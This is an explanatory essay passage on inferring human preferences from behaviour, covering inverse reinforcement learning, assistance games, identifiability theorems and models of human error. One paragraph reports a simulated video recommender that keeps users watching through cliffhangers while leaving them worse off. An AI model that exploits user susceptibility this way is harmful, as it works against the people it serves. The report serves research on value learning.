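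Field experiments are a harder test because they change the conditions. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006) and Lee and colleagues, who each fitted a model to a control group and then accurately predicted how a treatment group would behave. This suggests that the identifying assumptions were at least approximately right for the changes those experiments made. Designers can't run such an experiment for every new situation an AI system might meet, but they could hold back one changed environment and test the learned reward there before relying on it elsewhere.

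### Keeping the reward uncertain

Every method except the Bayesian one ends with a single reward or policy. A system that acts on a single estimated reward has no reason to check with anyone, even if the estimate is wrong. Assistance games, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, address this by making the person and the system players in a game with a shared reward that only the person knows. The system starts with a range of possible rewards, learns from what the person does, and acts to maximise expected reward given its remaining uncertainty.

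The person can also act differently because the system is learning. In the ordinary inverse problem, Sam acts as if nobody were watching, but in an assistance game, Sam might point at a favourite pastry to help the assistant later, even with no time to eat one that day.

Uncertainty about what a person wants gives the system a reason to defer to that person. Suppose the assistant assigns a 70% probability to Sam wanting a pastry today and a 30% probability to Sam not wanting one. Ordering a pastry is worth 1 if Sam wants it and −1 if not, so its expected value is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first and orders only if Sam says yes, the expected value rises to 0.7, because the outcome is worth 0 instead of −1 when Sam doesn't want a pastry. Asking is therefore worthwhile as long as the interruption reduces the value by less than 0.3. The same reasoning can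 lead a robot to let a person switch it off, since the person may know that its next action would be harmful.

The advantage of asking depends on how reliable Sam is. If Sam gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth 0.7 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × *e*, or 0.7 − *e*. If *e* is above 30%, the assistant would do better, by its own estimates, to order without asking. It therefore needs a model of Sam's errors as well as of Sam's rewards, and a wrong model could lead it to question Sam needlessly or ignore Sam's objections.

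The approach makes good use of reward ambiguity. On the morning when the queue is hopeless, an assistant that gives the pastry reward and the queue reward equal probability would expect a reward of 0.35 from sending Sam to join the queue, 0 from telling Sam to walk on, and 0.4 from asking first, so it has a small reason to ask. An assistant that had settled on the queue reward would send Sam to join the queue without asking. But the first assistant asks only because a designer included both rewards among the possibilities.

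In an assistance game, the assistant assumes that the person has a reward function but is uncertain which one. If Sam has no preference between two jobs, and a small pay rise for one of them would not create a preference, no single reward function describes Sam correctly. The assistant will still grow more confident in the candidate reward functions that best fit Sam's behaviour, and as it does, it will see less value in asking Sam. A designer could add the possibility that Sam has no ranking of the jobs, but would then have to decide what the assistant should do in that case, because an instruction to maximise expected reward doesn't cover it.

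## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from errors

Inverse reinforcement learning always needs a choice model, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. Designers usually choose the model in advance and may choose badly. A better assistant might also learn the model from Sam's behaviour, using the same record to infer both what Sam wants and where Sam goes wrong.

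In "The easy goal inference problem is still hard", AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the problem as easy as he could by imagining an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer can predict the person perfectly but still has to work out what the person wants, which Christiano considered a wide-open problem. A more accurate model would only copy the person's mistakes more faithfully. Christiano called the model of error "the main affair" because a system that is to do better than the person has to know which parts of the behaviour to disregard as mistakes.

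Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that an observer in this position cannot identify what the person wants without further premises.

### Four explanations of one rule

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word *planner* for a choice model that turns a reward function into a policy. If Sam has reward function *R*, planner *p* and policy π, then *p*(*R*) = π. An observer who knows only π has to infer both *p* and *R*. This is like having to identify two numbers knowing only that their product is 12. They could be 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4.

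Suppose the assistant learns that Sam was on the phone on all three mornings without a pastry. After many more mornings, it is sure that Sam buys a pastry when off the phone and walks past when on it. At least four planner–reward pairs produce this rule, and each gives walking past a reward of 0.

| Explanation | Reward for buying | Planner | What would help Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastry lover | 1 every morning | Picks the better option, except when on the phone | A pastry every morning |
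| Pastry hater | −1 every morning | Picks the worse option, except when on the phone | No pastries |
| Creature of habit | 0 every morning | Follows the rule whatever the rewards are | Pastries make no difference |
| Never wrong | 1 off the phone, −1 on it | Always picks the better option | A pastry only on mornings without a call |

The last explanation is quite plausible, since Sam may think it rude to order while talking to someone else. We reject the pastry hater as implausible because of what we know about people, since nothing in Sam's record counts against that explanation. The Boltzmann formula allows it too. A 70% rate of buying fits a β of 1 with a utility gap of 0.85 in favour of pastries and a β of −1 with a gap of 0.85 against them equally well. Designers exclude the second fit by assuming that β is positive.

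Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is. Even if Sam wanted above all to see the café burn down, a suitable planner would still have Sam buy pastries there.

The theorem also works in the other direction, so for any planner that can produce the policy, some reward function makes it do so. A perfectly rational planner can produce any policy, because every behaviour, even that of Shah's twitching robot, is optimal under some reward function. The assumption that Sam is rational therefore fits anything Sam does, so its fit is no evidence that Sam is rational. Hutchison made the same complaint about economic theory in 1938.

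Bayesian methods do not avoid the problem, because they require prior probabilities for planners as well as rewards. The pastry-lover and pastry-hater hypotheses predict the same actions, so observing behaviour does not change the relative odds the designer assigned to them.

### What the regret bound means

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong. It proves a bound on regret, the difference between the value a system achieves and the best it could have achieved. In one example, a robot observes a high reward when it stands in the shower. That signal may be corrupt, so the robot might bake cakes instead, but the signal for cakes may be the corrupt one. The robot has no way to choose unless it can assume something about what kinds of corruption are possible.

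Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to behaviour, treating a person's policy as a corrupted version of the ideal one. Whatever the system does, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and gives the system at least half the largest possible regret.

Suppose the assistant can order Sam a pastry or not, and the right decision scores 1 and the wrong one −1. The assistant's regret is the difference between the best possible score and its average score. Not ordering has a regret of 2, the maximum, if Sam loves pastries, and so does ordering if Sam hates them. Tossing a coin scores 0 on average in both cases, so its regret is 1, half the maximum. No strategy has a lower worst-case regret, because any strategy's regrets in the two cases add up to 2. The general bound holds for the same reason, since a strategy's regrets under a reward function and under its exact opposite add up to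 the difference between the best and worst outcomes.

This bound is for the worst case. An assistant may do better, but Sam's behaviour alone cannot rule out a result this bad. The bound also includes reward functions that no human has ever had. Everitt and colleagues did not find their own version surprising, because allowing every possible corruption removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one.

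*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives a less extreme example of the harm from confusing wants with errors. It simulates a system that recommends one video a day. The videos have some features that users enjoy and others, such as cliffhangers, that only keep them watching. A system that knew everything about its users got them to finish about 77% of the videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. A system that recommended what users would enjoy most got them to finish only about 46%, but left them better off. Gorman and Armstrong built the difference between enjoyment and susceptibility into the simulation, so it shows how confusing the two can harm users, but not how a system could tell them apart.

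### Why simplicity does not help

In the more original part of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the pastry hater. Scientists usually rely on this preference, known as Occam's razor, when their data fit many explanations. For example, countless curves fit any set of measurements, but scientists draw a straight line if one fits.

They measure the simplicity of a planner–reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Suppose the shortest program for any pair that fits Sam's behaviour is a million bits long. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward, perhaps 20 bits long, turns this into a program for Sam's policy. Another 30 bits might turn the policy into the creature-of-habit pair, which needs only the policy, an instruction to follow it regardless,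 and a reward of zero. That pair therefore takes at most about 1,000,050 bits, hardly more than the minimum. The pair that is never wrong is also short, because its reward function checks whether an action matches the policy and its planner picks the highest reward. Negating that reward and having the planner pick the lowest gives another short pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these three pairs degenerate, because they fit any policy and contain no information about the person's mistakes. The pair people would consider reasonable also has an opposite of about the same length, just as the pastry hater is the opposite of the pastry lover.

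The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann set this aside by considering only languages in which steps like "apply the planner to the reward" are short. They also tried other measures of simplicity. Taking a program's running time into account does not exclude the creature of habit, since following a rule is no slower than following it for a reason. Limiting only the reward's complexity fails because the creature of habit has the simplest possible reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity fails because "pick the highest reward" is a very simple planner. Even requiring the two to be equally complex would allow a Sam who follows habit on some mornings and is never wrong on the others.

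### Is the reasonable explanation really longer?

A difference of 50 bits matters even next to a million, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. If the pastry lover were the shortest pair and the creature of habit were 50 bits longer, the prior would favour the lover by about a quadrillion to one. A reviewer of an earlier draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper made a related criticism, that the constant in their theorem could be large and that they should give an upper limit for it. The argument against Occam's razor therefore requires the reasonable pair to be longer than the degenerate ones, as well as the degenerate ones to be close to the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that the reasonable pair is longer as a conjecture.

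Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture partly by pointing out how complicated human error is. In one experiment, people's bids for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A reasonable planner would have to include this effect and its size, which was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

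Critics reply that this shows only that the reasonable pair is long, not that it is longer than the alternatives. Any explanation of a person's complete behaviour has to be long. If Sam really pursues goals with a limited memory and a wandering attention, the shortest program for Sam's behaviour might contain those goals and limits. The creature-of-habit pair, which has to include a program for that behaviour, would then contain them too and be slightly longer.

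The best answer is that a reasonable pair contains information that the policy lacks. It gives the size of Sam's mistake in every situation, whereas the pairs that treat Sam as a creature of habit or as never wrong include no mistakes. Unless a short procedure can work out the mistakes from the policy, describing them takes extra bits. The reviewer who had questioned the constant found this convincing. It is not a proof, because an undiscovered short procedure might exist, and nobody has ever had a person's complete policy to test one on.

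The conjecture matters less than it first appears because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Slovic and Tversky studied Allais's gambles in 1974, their subjects disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An error and a preference for certainty explain the same choices equally well. One explanation may be a few bits shorter, but it is hard to see why that would make it the correct account of what these people want.

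The pastry hater is an even harder case for Occam's razor. One program might store a number for each option and pick the highest, while another might store the same numbers with their signs reversed and pick the lowest. Both make the same choices, and neither is noticeably longer. If the numbers in each program are the person's rewards, the first person gets what they want most and the second gets what they want least. Ruling out the second requires assuming that people do better by their own standards than they would if they were trying to fail. Almost everyone would accept this very weak form of rationality, but it doesn't follow from a preference for shorter programs.

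### The comparison with physics

Another objection is that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as the assistant combines a planner with a reward. Physics also allows degenerate explanations, such as a law that does nothing and initial conditions that list everything that happens. If physicists can still use Occam's razor to find the laws of physics, perhaps the assistant can use it to find Sam's wants.

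*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short post defending the paper, answers with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour general relativity over the angels, but an engineer could use either theory, so the choice makes no practical difference. The choice does matter when a system attributes preferences to someone, because the system acts on them. A commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every day. They may want the coffee, or they may want to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. One could also claim that everyone wants heroin and that not trying it is the mistake, since people who do try it behave as if they want more.

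This answer is mostly right but incomplete, because physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances. A theory that only lists events would imply that posting nuclear launch codes online changes nothing, since the same events are on the list either way. But physicists can change the conditions of an experiment and see what happens. The assistant has no equivalent test, because the pastry-lover and pastry-hater accounts of Sam predict the same behaviour in every possible circumstance and differ only on what would be good for Sam.

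### New environments and forced failures

Watching Sam on mornings with a hopeless queue could show whether Sam likes pastries or queues. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that new environments can resolve this ordinary reward ambiguity, but this works only if the choice model stays fixed. Sam joins a hopeless queue 48% of the time if the reward for joining is −0.1 and β is 1, and also if the reward is 0.1 and β is −1. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves behaviour the same in every environment, because the two minus signs cancel.

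*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a more realistic model, where a user repeatedly chooses between options of unknown quality and learns from the results, but may perceive those results wrongly. Suppose a user notices 80% of good meals and mistakes 10% of bad ones for good. At a restaurant where half the meals are good, this user will judge 45% of them to be good (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5). An unbiased user with the same initial beliefs, eating at a restaurant where 45% of meals really are good, will behave identically. Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer who sees only the users' choices can do no better than guess which of them is biased.

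They also found that experiments help when users have a confirmation bias, which leads them to dismiss bad results from an option they already trust. If the observer makes that option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user keeps choosing it. The same test can fail for the restaurant users' bias, which does not depend on what they already believe. If a user with that bias never mistakes a bad result for a good one, they see a forced failure the same way an unbiased user does.

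The test also depends on the observer knowing what kinds of users there might be. If Sam kept going to a café through a month of stale pastries, the test would classify Sam as biased, though Sam might be a friend of the owner.

### How people read each other's goals

People who see someone walk into a glass door don't conclude that the person wanted to. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people have little trouble recognising and allowing for one another's mistakes. People routinely infer what others want from their behaviour, which is puzzling if such inference is impossible.

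Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people too, so people who agree about what somebody wants must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. They call these normative assumptions, and not all of them can come from observing behaviour. Gorman and Armstrong give the example that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. The example seems too obvious to mention, and programmers may add such assumptions without noticing, for example when they correct "obvious errors" in a dataset.

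The reply explains how people manage, but it doesn't show that their readings are accurate, because people who share an assumption will agree even if it is false. People have some reason to trust their shared assumptions, since they have similar bodies and brains, and someone who has walked into a glass door knows what it was like. This reason is weaker for people who differ more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Each group would find its own explanations obvious, and a system that learned its assumptions from one group might misread the other.

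### Asking Sam, or looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. *The Specification Trap* (2025) likewise describes the assumption that people are approximately rational as the is–ought gap "presented as a modeling choice". The comparison fits the question of which of Sam's wishes should count, but whether Sam enjoys pastries is a question of fact, and evidence other than purchases may help to answer it.

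Sam's answers to questions are also behaviour, so a complete policy already includes them, and the pastry hater's planner could make Sam praise pastries as well as buy them. The assistant can learn what Sam wants by asking only if it assumes that Sam usually knows and tells the truth about such things. Gorman and Armstrong point out that people often don't say what they really want. For a question about pastries, though, this assumption is much safer than assuming that Sam never makes a mistake, and it doesn't require the assistant to assume that Sam has a complete ranking of anything.

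An observer could also look at how a person reaches decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her very strong hand loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and have calculated that he is unlikely to hold those cards, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. Her two possible reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it bets when those chances are high or low.

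Evidence of this kind falls outside the theorem, which covers only policies. For example, if Sam's brain compared the expected taste of a pastry with its price before each purchase, that could count strongly against the explanation that Sam is a creature of habit. But the observer has to know what each part of the mechanism represents. A variable labelled "chance of winning" in Alice's code might measure something else, and neurons have no labels. The observer would then have to decide which part is the want and which is the error. If one process in Sam's brain responds to the smell of baking and another to thoughts about health, a scan might show both clearly without showing which one an assistant should serve.

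### Choosing premises that data cannot supply

Robbins held that some understanding of preference has to come before the data. Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports that claim, but not his particular premise. An assistant could assume that Sam always does the opposite of what Sam wants and fit every purchase just as well, so a designer who prefers to assume rationality needs a reason from outside the data. The same applies to assuming Boltzmann rationality. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that a person would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly to choose with exactly the probabilities in the formula.

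Reward learning can still be useful in practice despite this result. Another reviewer objected that Armstrong and Mindermann's paper included no experiments with people, and that existing methods work well enough despite the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that current methods can do well on well-specified problems. Christiano thinks this is because people behave almost rationally in narrow tasks such as driving somewhere, so a simple model of error is nearly right. He doubts that the same model would work for designing a city or running a company, where a system is supposed to improve on human decisions and has no simple standard for recognising a mistake.

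Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest premises and enough data will determine the rest. Forbidding the three degenerate pairs by name would not be enough, because a designer would also have to exclude endless variants, such as a Sam who acts out of habit only on weekdays. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list of normative assumptions would be far too complex to write by hand. They suggest that value learning has to be at least partly supervised, meaning that people give the system some of the answers.

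Schwarzer and colleagues take this approach further by training a system on examples of behaviour paired with the reward the person was pursuing, so that it learns to infer reward from behaviour without an explicit model of error. If the people in the examples always did the opposite of what they wanted, the system could learn to reverse their behaviour, as long as people kept acting the same way after training. The method's premises are now in the reward labels. In a simulated robot task, researchers know the right label because they set the goal. But to label Sam's mornings, somebody would already have to know whether the phone call made Sam forget the pastry or made it rude to buy one.

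## Wrong models of human error, and attempts to learn better ones

Any choice model a designer assumes will be partly wrong. If small errors in the model caused only small errors in the inferred reward, designers could expect gradual improvements to the model to improve their systems too. Otherwise, even a nearly correct model could produce a very wrong reward.

### Which errors each model tolerates

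Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagined an observer with unlimited data who assumes one choice model while the person follows another. They judged the inferred reward by two standards. The lenient one requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the strict one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

A model that assumes perfect choices cannot explain any action as a mistake. If Sam joins the queue on 99 mornings and walks past once, the model implies that both actions are equally good.

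The Boltzmann model does much better by the lenient standard. Even when a person's errors don't follow its formula, it correctly identifies the best policies as long as the person takes the best actions more often than any others and takes every action at least occasionally. These conditions still exclude people whose most frequent choice is a mistake by their own standards, such as the daily smoker who wants to quit.

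By the strict standard, the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong value of β. Suppose Sam picks a pastry 60% of the time, soup 30% and fruit 10%. With β at 1, the model implies that the pastry's value is 0.69 above soup's and soup's is 1.10 above fruit's, so soup is better than a coin toss between a pastry and fruit. But if Sam actually picks each food in proportion to its value, and the values are 6, 3 and 1, the coin toss is worth 3.5 on average, which is more than soup's 3. An observer using the Boltzmann model would then rank the three foods correctly but still give Sam bad advice about the coin toss.

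None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate found this surprising for the discount factor, which researchers often choose somewhat arbitrarily. They expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward, but left the question open.

### How a small error becomes a large one

Skalse and Abate's next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), did not support that hope. It measured the distance between two reward functions by removing the differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, scaling what is left to the same size, and comparing the results. A distance of 0 means the two functions rank all policies the same way, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Largely unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart, as are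 almost all pairs. Skalse and Abate proved that an observer with the wrong discount factor cannot guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one, however small the mistake.

Sam's morning shows how this can happen. Sam's rewards were −0.1 for joining the queue, 1 for buying and 0 for walking on or leaving, with a discount factor of 0.9. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 could fit Sam's behaviour perfectly with rewards of 88.91 for joining, −99 for buying, −100 for leaving and 0 for walking on. Joining and buying would then total 88.91 − 0.89 × 99 = 0.80, the same as under Sam's real rewards and discount factor. At Sam's real discount factor, however, the observer's rewards give 88.91 − 0.9 × 99 = −0.19, which implies that Sam should walk past the café.

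The error of 0.01 does so much damage only because the inferred rewards are huge and nearly cancel out. An observer who had fixed the rewards for walking on and leaving at 0, as economists often do, would have inferred −0.09 for joining instead of −0.1 and given Sam the right advice. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed. The theorem is a good argument for such restrictions, which have to come from something other than the observed behaviour, but a weaker argument against methods that already use them.

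A wrong model of what actions lead to can cause the same problem. Suppose 90% of the pastries are fresh and Sam can't tell which. Buying one is worth 0.9 if a fresh pastry is worth 1 and a stale one 0, but also if a fresh one is worth 0 and a stale one 9. An observer who is slightly wrong about the share of stale pastries can settle on extreme values that fit Sam's past choices but mislead in other situations.

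Even an observer with the right discount factor and account of outcomes can go badly wrong if the behaviour differs slightly from the model. Skalse and Abate proved this for every continuous choice model, meaning one in which a small change in the reward makes only a small change in behaviour. No such model can guarantee a distance below 1, however slightly the behaviour differs from it. With β at 1, Sam buys a pastry 50.25% of the time if it is worth 0.01 more than buying nothing, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the ranking.

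How much the reversal matters depends on why Sam's choices are so evenly split. A wrong ranking does almost no harm if Sam hardly cares about pastries, but it could do a lot if Sam cares a great deal and chooses almost at random.

### When a better model gives a better estimate

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a more hopeful result, but first proves a negative one. For continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, and any finite set of demonstrations, human behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead the observer to infer a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible.

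The proof relies on the person favouring exactly the recorded actions. A driver who turned the wheel by 3.217 degrees would have to specifically prefer that angle to 3.216 and 3.218. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, which seems right.

They then identified a condition that excludes such cases, called strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least some amount *c* everywhere when plotted against the reward parameters. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate should never make them switch to vanilla. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/*c* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's prediction, averaged over the situations the person encounters.

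Suppose the model predicts, from the true value of a pastry to Sam, that Sam will buy one on 65% of mornings. Sam actually buys one on 70%, because habit slightly raises the odds. The divergence is about 0.0056. If the value must lie between −2 and 2, then *c* is about 0.09, and the bound allows an error of up to 0.36 in the estimated value. The actual error is 0.23, since the observer attributes the effect of habit to a liking for pastries. A model that predicted closer to 70% would reduce both the bound and the actual error.

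Hong and colleagues tested this in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward, either with simulated biases or with a bias derived from real people's play. But they also found a simple navigation problem that violates their condition, so a designer can't assume the condition holds.

Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes a single reward fits the data best, which is false of most real problems. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. Pastry values of 0.01 and −0.01 are only 0.02 apart, but switching from one to the other reverses the ranking of buying and not buying. The distance between parameters is informative when the scale of the rewards is meaningful, but comparing rankings is safer when it isn't. In both papers, the designer still needs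 outside information to narrow the possible rewards before a more accurate choice model can be relied on to help.

### Mistakes that help the observer

Chan, Critch and Dragan argue in *Human irrationality* (2021) that an observer who knows how a person errs can sometimes learn more from that person than from someone who never errs. A biased person may behave differently under each of many rewards that would all produce the same behavior in someone who never errs.

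If Sam always chooses the better option, Sam joins the queue when a pastry is worth more than about 0.11, which is enough to make up for the wait. Now suppose Sam is a pessimist who thinks there is only a 20% chance that any pastries are left, although there always are. Sam then joins only if a pastry is worth more than about 0.56. An observer who knows about the pessimism and sees Sam join therefore learns that Sam likes pastries quite a lot. But if Sam values a pastry at 0.5 and walks past, an observer who doesn't know about the pessimism will wrongly conclude that Sam values it at less than 0.11.

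Chan and colleagues found a similar danger in tests on randomly generated decision problems and a driving simulation. Assuming Boltzmann rationality greatly harmed inference when the person had a different bias, such as myopia (short-sightedness about later rewards). But an observer who assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. In the driving simulation, even assuming the wrong type of myopia was an improvement.

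This is encouraging, because designers are more likely to know that people are short-sighted than to know exactly how short-sighted they are. It is less encouraging for people whose bias nobody has identified, because the researchers in these experiments choose the bias and so know what a correct model would look like.

### Writing the bias in by hand

The most direct remedy is to list the likely biases and include them in the choice model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience in which a reward after a delay of *d* is worth 1/(1 + *kd*) of its immediate value, where *k* measures the person's impatience. Their model treated a detour around a donut shop as a sign of temptation.

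Under this formula, people can change their minds as a reward comes closer. Suppose eating a pastry is worth 6 to Sam but would spoil a lunch worth 10 an hour later. With *k* at 1 per hour, the lunch is worth 5 when Sam is at the counter, so Sam buys the pastry. Twelve hours earlier, the pastry was worth 6/13 ≈ 0.46 and the lunch 10/14 ≈ 0.71, so Sam planned to skip the pastry. Ordinary discounting cannot produce this reversal, because it keeps the ratio between the two values the same however far away they are.

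Evans and colleagues modeled two kinds of impatient person. A naive Sam expects to stick to the plan, takes the usual street, and gives in at the counter. A sophisticated Sam foresees giving in and so takes another street. The observer starts with probabilities for Sam's tastes, impatience, self-awareness, and beliefs about which cafés are open. For each combination, it computes how likely the observed route would be, then updates all the probabilities together. It may then attribute a walk to a closed café to a false belief, whereas an observer using a simpler model would infer that Sam enjoys the walk.

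In this model, the undiscounted values of 6 and 10 represent what Sam wants, and the extra weight on the pastry at the counter is a failing. That is a normative assumption, which the formula doesn't justify.

The list of biases is also incomplete. Hong and colleagues mention myopia, excessive optimism and the distorted treatment of gains, losses and probabilities among the many biases that behavioural economists have found. A system with a short list will attribute any other error to whichever listed bias fits best. Making the list much longer gives the system more ways to explain the same behaviour, so it needs more evidence to choose between them.

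### Deriving errors from limited time

Some psychologists hope to replace the list with a single principle. In "Resource-rational analysis" (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose that people make good use of limited time and computing power. Researchers who apply the method first describe the problem a person faces, then specify which mental operations are available and how much time and computing power each uses. They work out which way of thinking best balances good results against the use of these resources, compare its predictions with people's behaviour, and revise their assumptions if the two don't match.

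The method can explain anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to a number they have just seen. Suppose someone starts from an anchor that is $40 away from their best possible estimate. Each round of thought halves the remaining gap, but is worth the effort only if it reduces the gap by more than $3. The first three rounds reduce it by $20, $10 and $5. A fourth would reduce it by only $2.50, so the person stops $5 short. This error is predictably towards the anchor, whereas Boltzmann noise would be equally likely to push the estimate in either direction.

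Resource rationality also offers a fairly natural definition of a mistake, as a choice the person would have made differently with more time to think. An assistant that has the time can correct such mistakes without questioning the person's aims. But the definition depends on knowing how much effort thinking takes, and a researcher who can set that freely can make almost any behaviour look like a sensible way to save effort. It also assumes that more thinking would lead to a definite answer, which Infante and colleagues deny for the customer choosing between cake and fruit.

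Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas built this idea into a method for inferring goals in "Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets" (2024). They assume that a person runs a planning procedure and stops after a limited number of steps, called the inference budget. The observer doesn't know the budget, so it estimates a probability for each possible budget together with the person's goals.

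Limited planning differs from random error, as when a chess player takes a pawn and then loses the queen. A player who looks one move ahead sees a gain of 1 point from taking the pawn. A player who looks two moves ahead sees a net loss of 8, because a queen is worth 9. If the alternative is a quiet move worth 0, a Boltzmann player with β = 1 would take the pawn about 3 times in 10,000 when looking two moves ahead, but 73% of the time when looking only one move ahead. The capture is therefore about 2,000 times as likely when the player looks only one move ahead, so the observer need not conclude that the player wanted to lose the queen.

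Jacob and colleagues tested the method on routes through mazes, people's descriptions of things to a partner, and human chess games. It matched or outperformed Boltzmann models in all three. The inferred budgets also correlated with measures of skill, including chess players' skill. This correlation is useful independent evidence, because budgets that only helped fit the moves might not have correlated with how well people play.

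Chess also makes the problem easier, since everyone knows the players want to win. Suppose instead Sam takes a well-paid job and regrets it a year later. Sam may not have thought far enough ahead, or may have thought it through and cared more about money then. The budget model can represent both explanations, but its success at chess doesn't show that it can tell them apart.

### Learning the choice model

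A designer can try to learn a theory of human error from data instead of writing one. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this in "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (2019). They trained a neural network to act as the planner, taking in a map and a reward function and producing the actions a biased person would take. Their simulated people had biases such as impatience and overconfidence, and moved around grid worlds.

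Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way across many tasks. In one version, they also gave the network the true rewards for some tasks, so it could learn the person's bias there and use it to infer the rewards in others. In another version, no rewards were available, and they assumed that the person was close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. Without that initial training, the network could have learned to plan backwards and reversed every reward, as the planner–reward theorems imply.

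Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias, but the network only approximated a planner, and its errors offset some of the gain. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, designers would need to combine learning with knowledge about human biases.

Psychologists have had more success at learning to predict choices, because they have far more data and can check a prediction without reward labels. Joshua Peterson and colleagues (*Science*, 2021) collected people's choices between two gambles in nearly 10,000 problems, whereas earlier studies had typically used a few dozen or a few hundred. The team trained neural networks under progressively weaker theoretical restrictions. The most restricted networks had to calculate expected utility and could learn only the shape of the utility function. Others could also learn to give probabilities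 too much or too little weight, as in prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice. The least restricted could evaluate each gamble differently depending on the alternative.

With this much data, the less restricted networks predicted better, and the best predictions came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. Peterson and colleagues used this finding to build a simpler model that mixes several ways of valuing money and probability, with the mixture depending on the pair of gambles. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people have one fixed valuation for each gamble and add random noise to it. However, the data came from small gambles with stated odds, so they are weaker evidence about choices between careers or friends.

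Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) worked at a much larger scale to build Centaur, described in *Nature*. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama language model on text transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which included more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data more accurately than existing cognitive models did. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure.

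Critics doubt that Centaur works as people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that in memory tests it recalled far more digits than any ordinary person could. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with one telling Centaur to give a particular answer, and it often kept predicting the answers people had given to the original task. This suggests that it relies partly on patterns in the transcripts that have little to do with understanding the task. Defenders can reply, as Friedman might have, that a model may predict well within its range without resembling people outside it, but a value learner has to interpret people's choices in situations that no experiment has covered.

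### Why good predictions do not reveal mistakes

Suppose researchers addressed all these criticisms in a future version of Centaur, and it predicted every choice Sam would make. The assistant would then have the complete record of behaviour that Christiano imagined, but the record would still not show which of the predicted choices were mistakes.

Economists draw a similar distinction. Rawat and Rust contrast models that only summarise behaviour with structural models that infer preferences, and only the structural models require an assumption of rationality. A model that only summarises behaviour can even forecast the effects of a new policy if past policies varied enough. But it can't be used to determine whether people would be better off, because nothing in it represents what is good for them.

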